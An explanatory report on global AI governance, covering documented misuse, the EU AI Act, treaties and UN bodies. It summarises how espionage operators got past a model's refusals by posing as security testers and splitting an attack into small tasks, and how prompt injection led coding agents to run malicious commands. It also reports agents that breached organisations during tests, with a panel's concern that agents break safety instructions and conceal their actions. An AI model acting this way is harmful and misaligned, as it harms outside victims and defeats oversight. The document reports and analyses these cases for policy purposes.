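# Can Global Governance Keep Advanced AI Fair and Prevent Its Misuse as Capabilities Grow?

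## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the body of rules, institutions and shared practices that apply to AI across national borders. It includes treaties and technical standards that companies adopt by choice, but it does not mean a world government. Governments, companies and the UN called for stronger governance in November 2026. On 9 November, nine governments and nine AI companies signed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety and security. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI's risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But Donald Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI,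 according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

Calls for global governance of AI rest on the claim that coordinated international oversight can prevent the exploitation of advanced AI and keep its use fair and appropriate, even as the technology's capabilities grow fast. This claim combines four statements, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

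1. Coordinated oversight can reduce misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI systems by people to do harm.
2. Coordinated oversight can make the use of AI fair and appropriate.
3. Coordinated oversight can do both at once.
4. Coordinated oversight can do so while capabilities grow fast.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. If governments agreed to confine the strongest models to a few dozen vetted firms in rich countries, computer attacks might fall, but most of the world would have no access to the best tools. If they instead spread cheap AI everywhere and did nothing about attackers, access would widen but misuse would go unchecked. Reducing misuse and widening access could each be feasible alone but not together, if the measures that serve one undermine the other.

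Speed is a separate difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, observe that the best systems improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. As an example of how a rule can become outdated, they cite rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to raise a model's performance by using more computing power when it answers a question, so a model can grow more capable without crossing that threshold.

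The word "can" is also conditional. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, argues that the effect of coordination depends on who takes part, whether they do what they agreed to, and whether the agreement covers the people and activities that produce the hazard. The paper does not require identical laws everywhere.

### Models, safeguards and compute

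A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can perform many kinds of task. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at a given time. This relative definition is awkward for rule-makers because a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, but can still do just as much harm as before.

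Who controls a model after release depends on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps them, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor those requests, repair a fault for every user at once, close an account or withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, disabled two models for all users for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A US government directive had required it to suspend access for foreign nationals, and it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

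Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot shut it off. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters many casual wrongdoers, but copies that people have already saved still work. A skilled user can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Open weights also let a small laboratory adapt a model to a minority language, or a business keep sensitive data off another company's servers. Because they bring both these risks and these benefits, open-weight models are central to many disputes about oversight.

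Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model for harm. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who its customers are. Protecting the files that contain the model's weights is also a safeguard, since a thief who copied them could run the model without supervision. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. No safeguard works every time. Users can sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, so developers combine several safeguards.

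Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. They reproduce figures showing that the United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2%. Regulators are interested in compute because data centres are large, expensive and hard to move, whereas a file of weights can be copied in hours. Compute also raises a question of fairness, because countries that own little of it must rent what others built.

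### Rules that bind and rules that do not

Governance is binding when someone with legal authority can compel compliance or punish a breach. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University classes the EU's AI Act and California law as binding and the US federal process under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary, according to a summary in Biometric Update.

The Paris Call is a voluntary instrument. Its text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), sets no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation, meaning tests by people who do not work for them, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company could decline a test and plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

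Still, a rule's legal form is a poor guide to its effect. A voluntary standard gains force when a parliament writes it into law or a large customer refuses to buy without it. A treaty does little if the states that host the leading developers don't join. According to Bengio and colleagues, most AI risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, and 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during the previous year. Nobody could say with much confidence how well those frameworks worked.

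### Exploitation, fairness and appropriate use

"Exploitation" has two senses, and the claim requires both. The first is misuse, in which people exploit AI to do harm, as when a fraudster fakes a voice or a criminal group has a model write malicious code. In the second, someone uses AI to take advantage of people over whom they have power. An employer or a government might do this without breaking any law. For instance, Bengio and colleagues point out that systems that help officials make sense of vast streams of data could also be used for surveillance and social control.

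The two senses overlap in cases such as fraud, but they call for different remedies. A model's safeguards screen mainly for harmful requests. A request to sort job applicants by the lowest wage each would accept looks like ordinary data analysis, so a model may well carry it out. Protection against that sort of harm has to come from rules on the employer.

"Fair" refers to how AI's benefits, risks and burdens fall among people and countries, including who gets access and who has a say in the rules. "Appropriate" means that a particular use suits its setting, meaning that it is lawful, someone has tested the system for that task and the people involved, and a person is accountable for the result.

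A clinic could have the same medical chatbot as a hospital in Paris, on the same terms, and still use it inappropriately because nobody had tested it in the language the clinic's patients speak. According to allAfrica, the UN Scientific Panel, 40 experts who assess evidence for member states, reported in November 2026 that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African and Caribbean languages.

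Neither "fair" nor "misuse" has an agreed measure. The signatories of the Paris Call want AI that is "widely available to all", which is a standard of access. Guterres wants AI to reduce inequalities between countries, which is a much more demanding standard. Governments also rank the dangers differently. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg finds that perceptions of risk diverge sharply between the developed and the developing world. The evidence is uneven too. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to frontier risks and left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had included, so their review covers misuse much more fully than fairness.

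### Three positions on global rules

People who call global rules indispensable point out that AI crosses borders but national law mostly does not. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that single countries struggle to constrain AI effectively yet cannot escape its effects, and they want a framework with the UN at its centre. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that good government at home does not remove this exposure, because states share infrastructure, data flows and supply chains. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, add that warnings from AI companies' own leaders make international legal work urgent.

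Others think national law and company practice are enough. Each government can regulate the developers on its own soil, and companies have their own reasons to keep abusers out. OpenAI and Anthropic already verify identities, monitor use and revoke access for their most advanced cyber capabilities. Trump thinks international control would hold the United States back in its race with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a different case for acting alone, one that leaves room for regulation. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so if American firms held back new models for six months of testing, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait roughly six months to learn from them. If that is right, the United States can regulate without waiting for a treaty, though American law might still not protect Americans from a model released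 elsewhere.

Others would settle for cooperation among a few willing states because they think it is the most that can be achieved. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, sees little hope at present of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes an international standards body instead, which would not inspect companies. Members would write its standards into their own laws, and the body would certify members and encourage trade in AI among those that comply, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay. The National's editorial *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe*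 (2026) describes one such small group: the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries, which signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 to protect AI supply chains and infrastructure. The editorial treats the declaration as a step towards wider rules, not as the most that can be achieved.

The four-part claim holds only that coordinated oversight can work, which is weaker than calling it "indispensable" because it would remain true even if national law worked nearly as well. The answer may also differ from one harm to another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, concludes that domestic regulation might deal with some risks while others may require international coordination. This conclusion rests on informed opinion rather than measurement, but it fits the variety of harms better than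 a single answer would.

### What would count as success

Oversight cannot reduce harm to zero, and neither does any other body of law. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes of AI that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though the right choices can make them very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Amodei's essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that even Anthropic's best practice comes close.

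A workable test is that global rules succeed against misuse if less harm occurs with them than would have occurred without them, and succeed on fairness if access, benefits and influence end up less unequal than they would otherwise have been. Without global rules, there would still be national statutes, company safeguards and informal contacts between governments, so the test should count only what global rules add to these. Global rules also have drawbacks to weigh against the gain. Bengio and colleagues list lost sovereignty, less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations.

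Nobody can observe that comparison directly, because the same years cannot happen both with and without an agreement. Suppose serious AI-aided attacks doubled in the three years after an agreement. If they would otherwise have tripled, the agreement worked, even though attacks rose. Existing incident counts have the same problem. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Far more people also began to use AI in those years, and far more journalists began to write about it, so we cannot tell from these counts how much more dangerous each use became.

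Comparing countries that sign an agreement with countries that do not is misleading, because governments that sign are probably more careful to begin with. The agreement can also affect countries that did not sign. A company may apply the strictest rules it faces to all its customers, which improves matters in those countries, or it may move to wherever the rules are loosest. Prevented attacks are also hard to count, because an attacker who gives up when a safeguard stops him usually leaves no record. Investigators can observe narrower things, such as whether a safeguard withstands attack in a test, whether a company changed its conduct after a rule took effect, and whether states kept comparable agreements about other technologies.

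## What misuse of advanced AI has been shown so far?

Attackers who give up leave no record, so what we know about misuse comes from four kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in strength. Documented incidents are real acts that investigators have traced, but a single incident cannot show how common such acts are or whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI. Controlled experiments, in which researchers give AI to some volunteers and not others, can show whether it made the difference, but volunteers may behave differently from criminals. Developers' own judgements rest on tests that outsiders usually cannot repeat. Forecasts concern harm that has not happened yet.

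It also matters who does the harm, because a company can close a fraudster's account but can do little about a police force that runs its own copy of a model.

| Who does the harm | What they use AI for | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Fake sexual images, fraud, help with computer attacks | Documented incidents |
| States acting abroad | Espionage | One detailed account by the company whose model the spies used |
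| People seeking biological or chemical weapons | Laboratory advice | One small experiment and developers' own judgements |
| Propagandists | Persuasion, faked recordings | Experiments, and incidents whose effect is unclear |
| Governments and companies acting on their own people | Surveillance, manipulation | Scattered studies and lawsuits |

The UN Scientific Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), drew on all four kinds in its preliminary report, published in July. The Panel treats as established that criminals have used AI to help with computer attacks and that sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) circulate more often than before. It is less certain about worse harms, saying that advanced systems "may allow" novices to misuse biotechnology or manipulate financial markets. Its members endorsed a broad consensus but not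 every sentence. The General Assembly limited the Panel to non-military matters, so the report omits armies' use of AI, a large gap in any account of how states use it.

### Computer attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of AI-run espionage. In mid-September 2025, the company detected spies using its model in an operation it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

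Claude's training should have led it to refuse to help with the attack. The operators got past this training by posing as employees of a security firm testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to breaking in. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

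Claude was unreliable, however. Its output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can download, and wrote the software that connected them to Claude. Anthropic concludes that less skilled groups could soon do the same.

This account comes only from Anthropic. The company did not name the victims, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and that its staff catch abusers. It infers that attackers probably use other leading models in similar ways, but it can see only how people use Claude. Still, it has little reason to invent a story in which spies fooled its product for long enough to break into several organisations.

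Bengio and colleagues' review, which came out a few months later, found no reported case of a fully autonomous attack, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. That is compatible with Anthropic's account, since people still made the key decisions. Attackers can also hijack someone else's AI system. The Panel cites research on widely used coding agents, AI programs that write and run code for their users. Instructions hidden in the documents or code that the agents read led them to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

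OpenAI's decision about its model GPT-6 Astra concerns what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model had them. OpenAI's own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, sets two conditions, and a model that meets either one is Critical:

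- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

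These results are impressive, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. The published benchmark results come from a version with special access for security work, which ordinary customers do not get. When OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve that got past the model's own refusals.

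The same skills help defenders. The Panel reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers do not publish their totals, so it is hard to tell whether they or defenders are gaining more.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The best direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the other group, or about four people compared with five.

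The series was too hard to show whether AI helped, because nearly everyone failed. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have come out ahead.

The researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so the trial does not establish whether AI helps novices.

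The trial also tested models from mid-2025 and did not include trained biologists. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. An expert stuck on one step might gain more from a model than a novice who struggles with every step, or might gain nothing because the expert already knows what the model knows.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. These judgements are consistent because a model could speed up a capable team's work on a known weapon without being able to help it create a new one. But outsiders cannot easily check where Anthropic drew the line,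 and publishing the tests in full might help attackers.

The Panel cites studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop and use engineered organisms. But it says it cannot draw confident conclusions about malicious use by non-state groups, because the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, went further when the report came out, saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, whether by itself or through malicious users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. That is a good reason for caution, but not an estimate of how likely such harm is.

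### Persuasion and elections

Experiments on persuasion have given clearer results. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed answers on a questionnaire because donors give up money.

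Earlier studies suggest that persuasiveness depends heavily on how developers and users set a model up. According to the Panel, extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and well-chosen instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. After such training, small models that anyone can download could match the leading ones. In one laboratory study, a model tuned for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Between 15% and 40% of the claims such models made were probably misinformation, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones.

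None of these experiments was itself misuse, and a health service could use the same skill to encourage vaccination. The participants had also agreed to take part. A propagandist has to get strangers to start and continue a conversation with a machine, which is probably harder than persuading them.

Outside the laboratory, researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. In one case, automated phone calls in the cloned voice of a sitting head of state urged people not to vote in a primary election. These incidents are undisputed, but their effect on election results is much less certain. The Panel refers to elections that deepfakes "heavily influenced", but acknowledges in its longer discussion that experts dispute some of the cases. That discussion includes Romania's annulled presidential election, where part of the argument was about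 how often a platform had shown users one candidate's content. The platform disputes the findings, and a system that ranks posts is quite different from a model that writes speeches or copies voices.

### Sexual images and fraud

Some of the best-documented misuse does not require a frontier model. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025. The Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Women make up the vast majority of people in deepfake pornography, and abusers have targeted female journalists, which can discourage women from taking part in public life.

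Much of this happens through simple apps. Offenders can also retrain an open-weight model on abuse images, which a company cannot prevent by filtering its own chatbot. Mainstream products have also come under suspicion. In January 2026, California opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, over nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and material showing child abuse, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

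Fraudsters also increasingly use deepfakes, according to a summary of Bengio and colleagues' review published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Many of the tools cost little or nothing, require no technical skill and let people remain anonymous. The amount of money victims have lost because of AI is much harder to estimate. Someone who sends money after a call from a supposed relative may never learn whether the voice was AI-generated or a good human imitation, and the police may have no reason to record which it was.

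### Governments and companies acting on their own people

The Panel finds that AI has made it easier for governments and businesses to watch whole populations. How a particular government uses this ability is harder to establish, because the agency that does the watching also keeps the records.

The Panel also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter media control. This may be a side effect of censorship, because if a government allows only friendly newspapers, friendly text will fill the models' training data even if no official was thinking about AI.

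Some of the evidence against companies comes from lawsuits alleging that companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, contributed to self-harm and suicide among children and adults. According to the Panel, chatbots tend to flatter users because people prefer agreeable answers, and flattery prolongs conversations. A company that knowingly used flattery to keep vulnerable people talking would be exploiting them, but failing to notice the danger would be negligence rather than misuse. Courts may settle which description fits, but for now these are allegations.

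Anthropic could catch the spies because they used a service it could monitor. No company can monitor a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, and a company that harms its own users is unlikely to report itself. Evidence on this kind of misuse is thin partly because outsiders can see little of it.

### Incident counts

Recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to figures that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh took from the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor collects incidents from news reports, so the count leaves out any harms that journalists didn't write about.

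Suppose 10,000 harmful events happened every year, and the press covered 4% of them in 2019 and 79% in 2024. The number of reported events would rise from 400 to 7,900 even though harm had not changed. The real change in coverage was surely smaller, and harm has very probably grown too.

The count also covers more than misuse. Over 60% of the incidents concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability, categories that can include faulty products and biased decisions as well as deliberate attacks. The count may also understate the worst misuse, because successful spying is unlikely to reach the news and a campaign against 30 organisations might count as one incident, the same as a single fake photograph.

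Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also cite 11,079 cyberattacks that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded between July 2023 and June 2024, and a projection of $10.5 trillion in yearly losses from cybercrime. Neither figure separates out the share that involved AI.

Companies' own tallies need the same care. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, tags Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse with 37 of the company's labels for the actors it tracks. Anthropic's November 2025 report concerned only one actor, but it was about a single case, so the difference doesn't by itself show a surge in misuse. Hogan Lovells notes that Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to confirm whether AI had increased the number of real-world attacks. An annual survey of a random sample of people would not depend on journalists or companies' investigators, though victims would still have to know that AI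 was involved.

### Harm that no user intended

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts many open-weight models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. This was the most politically important AI incident of the year, though it was not misuse, since no criminal or spy had directed the agents. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel blamed the OpenAI case first on a neglect of basic security. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. These incidents changed the politics because the danger came from the developers. A government that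 worried only about criminals could leave companies to screen their customers, but screening does not prevent attacks that come from a company's own tests. The victims were outsiders who had no say in how the companies ran those tests, and the next victim could be in another country. The Panel published its findings on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, and raised the possibility that AI safety now affects the collective security of states as well as how companies govern themselves.

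## Which international rules and bodies exist, and what do they require?

No treaty on AI covers the whole world. Since 2023 governments have produced one law with heavy fines, one treaty that began in Europe, several sets of promises for companies to sign, two UN bodies that make no rules, and three joint appeals in the autumn of 2026 alone. We can compare them by asking whom each one binds, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

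| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based | Documentation; for the most powerful models also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |
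| EU AI Act: ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images | Anyone who sells or uses such a system in the EU | Not to do so | National authorities and the AI Office | Fines up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Laws or other measures that protect rights and democracy where AI is in use | A conference of the member states, from their own reports | Negotiation between states |
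| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that signed, by promise only | Set limits for severe risks and publish a plan for staying within them | Nobody with a formal role | Bad publicity |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Nobody; companies choose to report | Answers to a questionnaire on risk management | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers | Nothing |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nobody; government institutes cooperate | Work on shared testing methods | The members compare results | Nothing |
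| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Evidence reports and yearly discussion | No one | Nothing |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | Nobody | Asks for testing, common standards and a possible new institution | No one | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies that signed, by promise only | Common evaluation, accountability, incident sharing | No one yet | Bad publicity |
| Bridgetown summit | Nobody | Asks for a risk management framework and for investment | No one | Nothing |

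Only the EU's rules carry penalties serious enough to concern companies. A government can punish companies that trade in its market, but no institution has that power worldwide. Agreements that cover more countries also tend to require less of them. All 193 UN members may join the Global Dialogue, which doesn't oblige them to do anything, while the 27 EU countries have a law that allows regulators to take a product off sale.

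### The EU's rules and their reach abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom officials can deal with under European law. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, are therefore accountable to EU regulators for the models they sell in the EU.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of most open-weight models are exempt from the first two requirements.

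Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the potential for serious harm across the EU. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Computing thresholds go out of date, but the Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

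These duties began in August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. A rich developer might treat that as a cost of doing business, but it would find losing the European market much harder to accept.

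Enforcement of the EU AI Act starts with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests, sent to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

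The summer's break-ins by AI agents gave the Office a harder case. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. On 6 November the Commission therefore asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. A duty to report does little if the developer does not notice the incident. Fines cannot fix that directly, although the prospect of one may persuade a company to watch its agents more closely.

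Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources and relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says it has sent only requests for information so far. An investigation would have to deal with the Act's exemption for some research and testing that developers do before a model goes on sale, because these agents got loose during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. If it can't, the strongest AI law in force would do little about the year's most prominent kind of incident.

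It is also somewhat unclear whether the Act requires outside testing. Virkkunen described it as a duty for very capable models, but Article 55 requires testing without saying that outsiders must do it. The provision for outside testers comes from the EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies may follow as one way to show that they comply. A developer that rejects the code could argue that its own staff's tests are enough.

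Politics will also affect how strictly the Commission enforces the rules. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Campaign groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned selling or using AI systems in the EU that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) explains. Victims can complain to the authorities or go straight to court. Also on 2 December, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services. App stores and search engines are easier to find than the apps' makers, who may be anonymous and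 far from Europe.

### A treaty for states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed at the start, under President Biden. A signature only signals support. The convention takes effect a few months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, which had not happened by mid-2025.

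States that ratify the convention must make sure that AI does not undermine human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Among other things, they must have AI's risks assessed and give people a way to challenge serious harm. These duties apply fully to public authorities. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". States may also exclude activities that protect national security, so a government could ratify the convention without applying it to its intelligence agencies' use of AI.

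The convention requires states to report their actions to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss problems but cannot fine anyone. So even in force, it would reach a developer only through laws that the developer's government or its customers' governments then passed. It is still the only instrument in the table that is mainly about how governments treat their own people, and company safeguards are worst at stopping exploitation by governments.

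### Promises that companies make

In October 2023, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process code. The OECD opened a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on topics such as how they find risks, secure their models and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the replies without verifying them. A regulator or a large customer can compare the answers and ask why one company does something that another does not. Participation is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline to report.

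The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further on paper. Signatories promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, to publish how they would keep their models below those thresholds, and not to develop or release a model if they could not do so. Few other texts that companies have signed contain so strong a promise. The signatories included Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

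But each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra was therefore compatible with the Seoul text, although the company had called the model's cyber capabilities "critical". Companies are allowed to withhold commercially sensitive information, and the text names no outsider to review their decisions, so a company could break the central promise without anyone else being able to show it.

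Government scientists might supply part of the missing check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, renamed in late 2025, links government bodies that test AI, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Its members run joint tests and work to align their methods, which is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they give it different tools or instructions. The network has no power to demand a model from its developer or to delay a release.

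### The UN's panel and its forum

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs between reports, but it may not tell governments what to do. Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the Panel with the UN's climate panel, whose report cycles take six to seven years. The AI Panel's faster pace suits AI but leaves less time for review, and the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

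Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, recounts a dispute about the Panel's independence. His side wanted governments to have some say in its administration and more in choosing its experts. Rich countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. The resolution the two sides eventually adopted was vague and did not specify how the Panel should settle its own rules of procedure.

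Governments approve the summary of each climate panel report, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown. The AI Panel avoids that delay, but governments can more easily ignore conclusions they dislike. The AI Panel is also not fully independent of companies, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Guterres opened it by appealing for worldwide controls. The result was an 18-page summary of what participants had said, which the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. It identified broad agreement on some subjects, notably the protection of children, but contained no commitments.

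The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the Dialogue's universal membership gives it legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on the most important subjects, which would still fall far short of rules.

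The Panel's influence is easier to trace. At Bridgetown in November, Guterres cited the Panel's first report as evidence that safeguards lag behind AI capabilities, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. The Panel published its brief on loss of control on the same day that Norway and Finland launched their own appeal.

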